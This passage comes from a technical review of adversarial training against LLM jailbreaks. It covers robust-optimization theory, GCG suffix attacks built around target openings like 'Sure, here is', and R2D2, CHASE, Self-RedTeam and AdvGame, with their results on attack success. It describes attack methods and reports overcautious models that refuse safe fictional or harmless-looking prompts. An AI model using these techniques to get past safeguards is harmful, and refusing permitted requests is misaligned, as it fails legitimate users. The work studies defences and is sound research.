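Most of this theory also concerns sampling error, which disappears as the data grows, unlike an attacker's ability to disguise a request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore use two budgets in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The adversary first moves the data by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and the result may then differ from the test distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to $\gamma$. With $n$ examples, their guarantee fails with probability at most a constant times $e^{-n\gamma}$, where the constant depends on the range of possible inputs. A developer with more data can therefore reduce $\gamma$ while keeping $\varepsilon$ matched to what attackers can do. Guaranteeing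 robustness to perturbations of a given size requires a slightly larger budget in training, but they warn that too large a budget may harm performance on benign data.

### A worked example on shape

The direction in which the adversary can move matters at least as much as the distance, which is all we have considered so far. Suppose every prompt has a topic score and a framing score. The topic score is 5 for harmful prompts and 1 for benign ones, and the framing score reflects features such as tone, language or an invented backstory.

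If an adversary can change a prompt's framing as much as it likes but cannot change the topic, the model can be robust by refusing every prompt with a topic score of 3 or more and ignoring the framing. Benign users notice no difference, even though the set has an infinite radius in the framing direction.

Now let the adversary also lower the topic score by up to 4. A harmful prompt can then end up with the same two scores as any benign prompt, so the only safe rule is to refuse everything. With a limit of 3, the model could still refuse every harmful prompt and no benign ones by refusing at a topic score of 2 or higher. In the first example, the share of benign prompts refused rose gradually because those prompts were spread over the whole range from 1 to 5. Here it jumps from 0% to 100% once the adversary can cross the gap between the two groups.

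An ordinary ball extends equally far in every direction, so one that includes a change of 4 in framing must also include a change of 4 in topic. The developer then takes on the drawbacks of a larger set partly to cover changes that may never have been a worry. One remedy is to give distance more weight in directions that have a large effect on the loss, as in earlier sets that Chaouach and colleagues mention. In the example, the set could then include large changes of framing without including equally large changes of topic. However, the developer has to be able to tell the two apart, and topic and framing are not guaranteed to correspond to separate directions in a language model's embeddings or activations.

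### Reshaping the set

A developer with a second source of data can use it to rule out implausible distributions. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) draw one Wasserstein ball around the training data and another around a related dataset, and take the worst case over distributions that lie in both. If both balls contain the true distribution, so does their intersection, and the worst case over the intersection is no worse than the worst case over either ball.

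They tested this by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST and 1,000 auxiliary images from EMNIST, which come from different writers. They repeated this 25 times. The table gives the average error on new MNIST images with no attack, with an attack whose overall change to an image is limited, and with one whose change to each pixel is limited.

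| Training method | No attack | Limited overall change | Limited change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.55% | 99.93% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial | 1.55% | 3.36% | 2.60% |
| Adversarial, both datasets | 1.19% | 2.54% | 2.38% |
| Adversarial, one Wasserstein ball | 0.64% | 2.40% | 2.20% |
| Adversarial, two intersected balls | 0.53% | 2.12% | 1.95% |

The intersection did best in every column and on all ten other datasets tested at a fixed attack strength. It is unclear how much of this is due to the shape of the set. The one-ball model never saw the auxiliary images, so some of the last improvement may come from having more data. The model trained on both datasets is a fairer comparison in that respect, but it has no ball. Most of the gain on unattacked inputs came from adding the first ball.

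Finding the method's exact solution is also NP-hard, even with one example in each dataset, so Selvi and colleagues solve an approximation. They assume the developer knows the attack's strength, and the second ball must be large enough to allow for the real difference between the two sources. For language models, the two sources might be requests written by the developer and jailbreak attempts found in usage logs. Selvi and colleagues suggest extending the idea to text but have not tried it.

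Chaouach and colleagues shrink the set by assuming that parts of the data are independent. They build a separate ball for each part and combine them, so the rate at which the radius shrinks depends on the number of dimensions in the largest part instead of the total number. They also recombine the observations, so six observations of a quantity with two independent parts give 36 combinations, which approximate the true distribution better than the original six.

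One simulation involved choosing a site for a charging station used by two drones whose positions are independent. Over 30 runs, the structured set put the station much closer on average to the best site than an ordinary ball did. If attackers picked disguises without regard to topic, a developer with 100 attack prompts could similarly recombine their topics and disguises into 10,000 prompts. But attackers probably choose disguises that suit the request, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) relaxes the independence assumption by letting the observed variables affect one another through a causal structure, as long as the underlying sources of variation are independent.

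Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky (2025), in *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets*, use sets made of several smaller pieces, which can fit irregular data without covering the empty space between clusters. A developer might likewise use one piece for translations and another for role-play. The number of pieces can grow exponentially when decisions extend over many time steps, but Li and colleagues avoid searching each piece separately by combining them into a single optimization problem.

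Tsang and Shehadeh keep the original set but let the adversary control only part of the data. Their objective is

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\theta\,\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]$$

where $\hat P$ is the training data, $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ is now a number between 0 and 1, not the model's parameters. Setting $\theta=0$ gives ordinary training and $\theta=1$ gives full DRO. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the average loss was 0.15 and the worst case 0.75, so $\theta=0.2$ gives 0.27. They prove that the set always grows with $\theta$ if, for every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, it also contains all mixtures of that distribution with the training data.

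This is a reasonable model of a population in which most people are not attacking. It fits harmful requests alone less well, because an attacker who finds one working disguise can use it every time. The effects of changing the mixture are also less predictable than the formula suggests. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained image classifiers on a mixture of perturbation sizes, including zero. Doubling the sampling weight of unperturbed images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 92.08% to 92.77% for one network and from 94.19% to 94.56% for a larger one. Accuracy under the strongest perturbations rose from 43.45% to 44.85% for the smaller network but fell from 48.27% to 46.63% for the larger.

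### The argument that robustness must cost clean performance

Many researchers regard some loss of clean performance as unavoidable. *FrameShield* (2025), which presents a method for detecting unusual events in video, calls the trade-off "intrinsic to robust optimization in general". The simplest argument for this goes as follows. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary requests, and let $\theta_r$ be the parameters that minimize the worst case over a set of radius $r$. Then

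$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell_{\theta_r}\big]\ \ge\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell_{\theta}\big]$$

because nothing can do better on $P$ than the model that is best on $P$. This holds for every set, but it shows only that robustness cannot improve clean performance when the developer knows $P$ and can find the exact minimum. For robustness to have a cost, it must also be true that no model is best at both.

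This can be true because the adversary can make harmful prompts identical to benign ones, as in the examples above. It can also be true when the topics don't overlap, if the model relies on clues that the adversary can change. Suppose a model misreads the topic of one prompt in ten, but in ordinary use the framing perfectly separates harmful prompts from benign ones. With ordinary training, the model will rely on the framing and make no mistakes. Once an adversary can copy the framing of benign prompts, the model can use only the topic to tell them apart, so even the best robust model gets one prompt in ten wrong. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this kind of explanation to Ilyas and colleagues, who studied features that help with prediction but are sensitive to small perturbations.

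In other problems, a single decision is best at both. For a loss that is convex in an uncertain quantity that can take any real value, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* proves that the worst case over a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i)+\kappa r$$

where $\kappa$ measures the maximum steepness of the loss. If $\kappa$ is the same for every decision, the second term does not affect which decision is best. Scarf's newspaper vendor is such a case. The steepest loss per newspaper does not depend on how many the vendor orders, so the best order is the same at every radius. The claim that the trade-off is intrinsic to all robust optimization is therefore too strong.

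The developer also has only a sample from $P$, so a moderate radius can improve clean performance by preventing the model from fitting chance patterns in that sample. This is why the portfolios improved up to the critical radius, and it probably explains why the first Wasserstein ball cut the clean error reported by Selvi and colleagues from 1.55% to 0.64%. More data can also help, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* describes methods that use additional unlabeled images to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

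Even so, image classifiers usually do lose clean accuracy when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with a reference of 93.58%. Differences in architecture could explain some of that gap, but a substantial penalty remained between models with the same architecture. The penalty also varied between datasets. Changing the loss function does not necessarily remove it. When *FrameShield* used TRADES, a loss designed to balance accuracy and robustness, clean accuracy rose slightly but robustness fell noticeably.

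These figures may not carry over to misuse, because there the adversary changes only harmful prompts. In the topic example, the harmful group has to move by 4 to meet the benign group. If the adversary could also change benign prompts, each group would have to move by only 2. The two groups are therefore less likely to overlap for the same budget when only harmful prompts change.

Some of the overlap could also be avoided by excluding from the set any changes that make a request harmless, because the toward loss trains the model to refuse even those requests.

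That does not work for dual-intent requests, such as the one for code that encrypts files, because legitimate users and attackers can send the same words. Whatever set the developer chooses, the model cannot distinguish between them by the text alone. The developer must therefore accept some harmful replies, refuse some legitimate users, or use other information, such as who is asking.

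## Attacks that aim at one fixed reply

A developer who trains against text attacks has to give the adversary a loss to optimize. The most common choice is based on the probability of the first few words of a single reply. The adversary adds a string to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its answer with the target string, an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is".

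### Why attackers use a target string

Let $x$ be the harmful request, $s$ the added string of $m$ tokens, and $\hat y$ the target string, which has $k$ tokens. The adversary solves

$$\min_{s}\ -\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x\oplus s)\;=\;\min_{s}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta\big(\hat y_i\mid x\oplus s\oplus\hat y_{1:i-1}\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two strings. The model computes every term of the sum in one pass over the prompt and the target string, so the adversary gets a score without generating a reply. The score also has a gradient, which suggests which tokens to swap, and it can improve while the model is still refusing. A judge, by contrast, has to wait for a reply to score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the default cost of GCG at 256,000 forward passes through the model and 500 backward passes to compute gradients. It then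 needs only one generated reply and one verdict from a judge.

Aiming at the opening often works because models tend to continue the kind of reply they have begun. But the probability of the opening is only a proxy for harm, since a model can produce the whole target string and then continue with a safe reply. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) compared the loss on the target string with the outcome of attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Attacks with a high loss usually failed, but successes and failures overlapped considerably when the loss was low.

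The stand-in can also miss compliance when a model complies in different words. Beyer and colleagues point out that nearly all target strings follow the same template, so a model that naturally phrases its affirmative replies differently is harder to attack this way and looks safer than it is. Details unrelated to harm can also affect the result. In one of their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, mishandling a single whitespace token at the start of the target reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

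These errors distort the results when someone tests a finished model. In adversarial training, they also change what the model learns, because the developer trains it on whatever the search finds.

### R2D2

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, was the first method to make this kind of training work well on a large chat model. In an earlier experiment, training a model on a fixed collection of attack prompts had produced poor results. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a persistent pool of prompts and updated it as the model changed.

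Each of R2D2's 500 steps runs five rounds of GCG on each of eight prompts, which makes 20,000 rounds in all. The run starts with 180 prompts and replaces 36 at each of the nine resets before the end, so it covers 504 prompts and each gets about 40 rounds. A default GCG attack runs 500 rounds on one prompt. R2D2 therefore trains against a much shorter search than an attacker would typically use, although each prompt benefits from being searched against several versions of the model. Xhonneux and colleagues later cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 299 by perturbing embeddings instead.

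The smaller budget was enough to protect against full-strength GCG. Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B and measured a 5.9% attack success rate, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most robust open models. Running GCG for longer did not help the attack much, because it could not reach a low loss on the target string.

Protection against other attacks was uneven. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it comes from the same base model and uses similar training code. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over all of *HarmBench*'s text requests. The 5.9% was averaged slightly differently.

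| Attack | How it makes the prompt | Guided by the target string? | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds an optimized suffix | Yes | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt | Adds an optimized suffix | Yes | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten jailbreaks | Yes | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | A model writes prompts, imitating the best so far | Yes | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
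| Direct request | Leaves the request unchanged | No | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request in a fixed template | No | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Zero-Shot | A model writes prompts without feedback | No | 60.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| PAP | A model rewrites the request persuasively | No | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | A model revises the prompt repeatedly | No | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | A model explores a tree of revisions | No | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

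R2D2 did better than Zephyr against every attack, but only slightly better against TAP. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained through several rounds of manual attacks, was more robust than R2D2 to every attack in the table except the two suffix attacks.

### Suppressing the target string

This unevenness may arise because the model has mainly learned not to output the target string. Beyer and colleagues describe this as a form of data leakage, in which a defense trained on the same targets that attackers use looks strong until an attacker chooses another objective. Their example is R2D2, which resists AutoDAN but is weak against PAIR.

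The form of the loss makes this possible. Suppose that, for some adversarial prompt, the model opens with the target string 40% of the time, complies with different wording 30% of the time and gives the fixed refusal 30% of the time. If training removes the target string and scales up the other two in proportion, the model still complies half the time, down from 70%. But R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-p)$, falls from 0.51 to zero. This requires little change to the model, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making one token very unlikely is enough.

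The toward loss discourages this shortcut. In the example it falls only from 1.20 to 0.69, and it reaches zero only if the model always refuses. However, the developer computes it only on prompts found by a search for those that make the target string likely. Once that string is improbable everywhere, the search has little to guide it toward prompts that produce other harmful replies, so the developer may never apply the toward loss to them.

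Beyer and colleagues found direct evidence of suppression in other models. Several safety-trained models, including ones trained with the methods of Xhonneux and colleagues and of Sheshadri and colleagues, gave the standard affirmative opening a very low probability even when the request was harmless.

R2D2 must have taught the model something more general than suppressing the target string. In the table, success rates fell by more than three quarters for direct requests and human jailbreaks, which don't use the string. Suppression alone also wouldn't explain why Stochastic Few-Shot, which uses the string's probability to choose which prompts to imitate, still succeeded 43.5% of the time.

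It is less clear how much of this is due to the adversary. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but didn't train it to avoid harmful outputs, so it answered most harmful requests even when nobody disguised them. R2D2 includes refusal training as well as a search for attacks, and refusal training alone would probably have reduced the success of direct requests. Zephyr also had a further stage of training, which taught it to prefer better replies to worse ones, so the comparison isn't exact. To isolate the adversary's contribution, one would have to compare R2D2 with the same model trained on the same refusals without the search.

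The attacks that still work against R2D2 also have in common that they reword the request. GCG and AutoPrompt leave the original request in place and add text to it, and human jailbreaks insert it into a template. R2D2 stopped most of these attacks. PAP, PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot have a model write a new prompt, and R2D2 reduced the success rate of each by less than a third. Zero-Shot is an exception, since it also writes new prompts but rarely succeeded. This pattern is what one would expect after training against an adversary that could only change the text around a request. The model learned to recognize the request when the surrounding text changed, but was much worse at recognizing it when the request itself was reworded.

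R2D2 may also have learned to recognize how harmful requests are usually phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the grammatical style of *HarmBench*'s harmful ones, and R2D2 often refused them. They concluded that it had overfitted to the grammar of the harmful dataset. Earlier tests had missed this because they used the model's chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is, when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. R2D2's score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, had not suggested a serious problem, since Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5.

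Results for different kinds of request fit this explanation. When Mazeika and colleagues asked directly, R2D2 answered only 1% of *HarmBench*'s standard requests but 48% of its contextual ones, which come with a passage of background text. Zephyr answered 83% and 86%, respectively. The difference for R2D2 appeared without any attack, so hiding the target string cannot explain it.

### Suffix length as a budget

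R2D2's adversary had a limited number of search rounds. Its budget also includes the length of the string it can add. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

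They prove this for a much simpler system than a chat model, a transformer with a single linear attention layer that performs linear regression. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples, each a point with $d$ coordinates and its correct value, followed by a new point whose value the model has to predict. The adversary appends $M$ more examples and can shift each of their points by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected squared error under attack (halved, by convention) is at most

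$$C\left[\,d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\,\right]$$

where $C$ is a constant. If attackers use suffixes four times as long, the developer can keep the last term the same by doubling the length used in training.

The bound assumes that both suffixes are at most a constant multiple of $N$ in length, that $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and that the points' covariance is bounded. Training has to start from a particular kind of initialization and continue indefinitely, and it minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. The theoretical adversary is also untargeted, meaning it tries to make the prediction wrong in any way, whereas the attacks on chat models aim at a fixed reply.

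Even within this setting, the bound describes how the error can grow but does not show that it is small. Its exact form includes a term four times as large as the error of a model that always predicts zero, which is the regression equivalent of refusing everything. Because of the factor $N^2$, keeping the last term below a fixed constant requires a training length of at least the order of $\sqrt{N M_{\text{test}}}$. Since $M_{\text{test}}$ is at most of order $N$, this length is no shorter than $M_{\text{test}}$, up to a constant. The square-root rule describes how fast the training length must grow for prompts of a given size, but it does not show that a short suffix is enough in absolute terms.

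The experiments on real models are therefore the better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including against the longest suffixes. This training took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

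GCG's success rate correlated strongly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the claim that training on short suffixes helps against long ones, but it is weak evidence for the square root in particular, because any ratio that rises with the attacker's suffix length and falls with the developer's, such as $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, might show a similar correlation. For suffix attacks not used in training, the correlation was weaker on some models and disappeared on others, in some cases because hardly any attacks succeeded.

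Suffix length is a radius in the sense of the earlier sections, but here training with a smaller radius than the attacker's can still work. In the example with suspicion scores, a model trained for a change of 1 missed prompts that had changed by 3 because its rule was a fixed threshold. A language model can learn a feature that short and long suffixes share, such as a string of unrelated tokens after a request.

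A larger radius in this direction does little for attacks that work differently. PAIR does not add a suffix, and Fu and colleagues tested it on two of their models:

| Training suffix length | PAIR success on Vicuna-7B | PAIR success on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 53% | 20% |
| 20 | 42% | 25% |
| 50 | 55% | 26% |

Training on five-token suffixes gave most of the benefit. The small differences at longer lengths are hard to interpret with only 100 test requests. As with R2D2, some of the initial drop may come from training on refusals rather than from the suffixes. Longer suffixes did help Vicuna against DeepInception, another attack without suffixes. Its success rate fell from 76% without adversarial training to 39% at a length of 5 and to zero at 20. Longer suffixes can therefore improve protection against some attacks outside the training set,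 but a developer can't count on it.

### Transfer between text attacks as models grow

Larger models generalize better in many respects, so they might also need less variety in the attacks they train on. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study led by the research organization FAR.AI. They worked mainly with classifiers, which they made by adapting language models to tasks such as detecting spam and judging which of two replies is less harmful. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models used for adversarial training ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion.

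An adversary attacking a classifier makes the wrong label more probable, which is the error the developer wants to prevent. There is no target string to suppress. If robustness to one attack still fails to carry over to another, the cause must be the search space, the budget or the search method, rather than a poorly chosen objective.

Models trained against GCG also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time. This held at every model size, and larger models had no particular advantage. Training on a weak attack was less useful. When Howe and colleagues trained on suffixes of random tokens and tested with GCG, attack success on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less. They suspect that small models benefit just from seeing unexpected suffixes, whereas larger ones need more sophisticated examples.

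This reverses a result from the first version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, in which Howe, Zajac and colleagues reported that training on random tokens protected models with more than 100 million parameters well and smaller ones poorly. The first version tested with 10 rounds of GCG and the later one with 128, which could explain the difference, since protection that holds against a brief search may not hold against a long one.

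Larger models did hold up better when the adversarial string moved a short distance from its position in training. All the training attacks put it at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues instead inserted it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, although they ran this test only once per model because it needed more compute.

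Increasing model size also did not give defenders the advantage within the range studied. If a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. The developer's disadvantage was even greater when the string appeared somewhere new. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear if the trend continues.

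Mazeika et al. and Fu et al. both suggest training against several different attacks. For a fixed-target adversary, the results above indicate that it matters most to let the adversary move the string or reword the request, because this training often misses such prompts. Lengthening the suffix or searching for longer covers more of the same kind of attack.

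## Attacks that aim at any harmful reply

A property-targeted attack needs no reply written in advance. The adversary proposes a prompt, the model answers in its own words, and a judge scores the answer. Suppose an attacker model $\pi_\phi$ rewrites a harmful request $x$ as $x'$, and the judge's score $J(x,y)$ measures how far a reply $y$ does what $x$ asked for. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

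where $D$ is the set of seed requests. The innermost average is the expected judge score over the model's own replies. A fixed-target attack would put $\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')$ in its place, the log-probability of the target string $\hat y$.

The two objectives score some replies differently. Suppose the target string is "Sure, here is". If the model skips the string and goes straight into a numbered list of harmful instructions, a judge counts the reply as a success but the fixed target misses it. If the model opens with the string and continues with harmless information, the fixed target counts the reply as a success but a judge does not. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI describes replies of this second kind in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He says that OpenAI trains its models to agree to some harmful requests but leave out the harmful part, so a question about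 building explosives might produce a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture.

These attacks also make it harder for a model to look robust just by suppressing one opening. In the earlier example, suppressing the target string meant that a fixed-target attack could find nothing, although the model still complied half the time. With a judge that scores every harmful reply 1, the expected score would have fallen only from 0.7 to 0.5, and the search would have kept finding prompts to train on.

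The drawback is that the judge scores finished text, so the attacker can't follow a gradient from the score back to the prompt. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning instead, often a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several rewrites of the same request, and GRPO compares each one's reward $r_k$ with the others:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

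Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes rewrites with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the rest less likely. If four rewrites earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the last has an $A_k$ of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from them.

### Redwood Research's injury experiment

An early attempt to train against a property of the output used people as both attackers and judges. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research, 2022) describes a system that continues a three-sentence story excerpt by one sentence. Any continuation in which someone is injured counted as a failure, however it was worded. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters filtered out those it classified as injurious.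 To beat the classifier, an attacker had to write an excerpt and a continuation that people judged injurious but the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to be injurious.

The classifier went through three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote the first examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased them for the second round. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the three rounds, the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

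Adversarial training did not worsen performance on ordinary examples. Among about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 were injurious, and each classifier missed two or three of these, both before and after adversarial training. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this hardly affected story quality because the generator could propose another sentence. A chat model cannot try again in this way after it refuses a harmless request.

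The experiment showed that people can train a model against a property that nobody can write down as a target string, but it did not come close to eliminating failures. Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, and when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found failures that were more blatant. Some of the added robustness may have come from the classifier learning to recognize how contractors wrote. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to fine-tune a language model to take over the attacking.

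### CHASE

Reinforcement learning has since made automated attackers practical. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains one that starts without any examples of jailbreaks. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4, is told to rewrite a request and keep its intent, but not how to get past a refusal, so it has to learn by trial and error which framings work against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model CHASE defends. It trains on 1,000 harmful requests and writes eight rewrites of each.

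The attacker's reward is

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first factor is the reply's StrongREJECT score, which is zero for a refusal. The second is another judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the reply fulfills the original request. On 100 replies, that judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of three of the researchers.

Multiplying the factors stops the attacker from earning a reward by changing the subject. Suppose one rewrite turns the request into a harmless question and gets a detailed answer, scoring 0.9 for bypass and 0 for fidelity. Another keeps the intent and gets a partial answer, scoring 0.4 on both. Adding the factors gives 0.9 and 0.8, so the attacker would learn to change the subject. Multiplying them gives 0 and 0.16. The fidelity factor keeps rewrites that make a request harmless out of the adversary class, so the defender doesn't learn to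 refuse them.

The defender's training has two stages. The first applies GRPO to about 800 original requests and about 800 rewrites that got past the model. A compliant reply earns 0, and a refusal earns between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well the model explains the refusal and redirects the user to something safe. The untrained model refuses nearly all the original requests and complies with nearly all the rewrites, so replies to the same prompt earn similar rewards and GRPO has little to learn from. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none.

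The second stage makes those refusals consistent. For each rewrite, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many replies from the partly trained model and kept the best refusal, or had another model write one if there was none. They then fine-tuned the defender on equal parts of these refusals, its own refusals of the original requests, and helpful answers to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

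They tested the result on 200 harmful requests with five attacks not used in training. The mean StrongREJECT score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. As a control, they repeated the defender's training with successful prompts from PAIR in place of the attacker's rewrites and left everything else unchanged. This reduced the mean score by 28.6%. The table gives the scores for each attack, averaged over two sets of 100 requests.

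| Attack used in testing | Before training | Trained on PAIR's prompts | Trained on CHASE's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overall percentages understate the difference because PAIR is not a held-out attack for the control. Excluding PAIR, the mean falls by about 51% for the model trained on CHASE's rewrites and by 9% for the control.

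However, PAIR is also guided by a judge, so this comparison is between two property-targeted adversaries and can't show that aiming at a property works better than aiming at a fixed reply. It does show that a property-targeted adversary can be very narrow if all its prompts come from one method. Markasserithodi and colleagues credit the lack of templates, which they think led the attacker to discover framings that many jailbreak methods share. That is plausible, but testing it would also require an attacker trained the same way with templates. All the results come from a single base model.

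A lower StrongREJECT score also doesn't always mean more refusals. On one of the two sets of requests, the defender refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training, yet the score fell by 20% because the replies became less specific or convincing. Some of that drop may be because the defender became less capable. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

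The defender still answered all 100 ordinary requests in a separate test, but it complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 96% of those about public figures' privacy and 76% of those asking for definitions, but only 8% of those set in games or fiction and 16% of those about fictional characters' privacy.

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this drawback is also the method's strength, since most jailbreaks found in the wild rely on pretending or role-play. That may justify refusing requests for dangerous information in a fictional setting, but it is a weaker reason to refuse XSTest's prompts, which are safe. The model also answered only 24% of the prompts that use figurative language, which doesn't require a fictional setting.

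Two more rounds of attack and defense reduced the mean StrongREJECT score to 0.162 and then 0.115. The attacker got past the defender 76% of the time in the third round, up from 51% in the first, but the replies it obtained had become vaguer and less convincing. The MT-Bench and XSTest results are for the first round, so it is unclear whether the later rounds made the model less helpful.

### Attackers that learn during the defender's training

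Self-RedTeam trains the attacker and defender at the same time, whereas CHASE finishes training the attacker before it starts on the defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both roles, rewriting a request and then answering its own rewrite. In each role the model first reasons in private. A safety classifier, WildGuard, checks whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses as many points as the defender gains.

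They prove that the defender is safe if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero and a harmful reply scores below zero. If some prompt still produced a harmful reply at equilibrium, the attacker would use it, and the defender's score would fall below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge. Training may not reach the equilibrium, and the actual reward includes other terms, such as a penalty for refusing harmless prompts. The theorem therefore supports training both sides but doesn't guarantee that the finished model is safe.

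A similar method, AdvGame, uses two separate models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model able to write attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. At each step, AdvGame's attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge picks the better reply to each version and the better attack, and both models learn to favor the judge's choices.

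Both groups compared an attacker that keeps learning with one that doesn't. The table gives attack success rates on disguised requests from three collections. WildJailbreak is a large set of harmful and benign prompts, and DAN contains jailbreaks people shared online. The two groups used different models and judges, so the figures are comparable only within each method.

| Method | Attacks during training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
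|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| | Fixed dataset | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| | Attacker that keeps learning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.6% | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| | Fixed attacker | 16.6% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| | Attacker that keeps learning | 8.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

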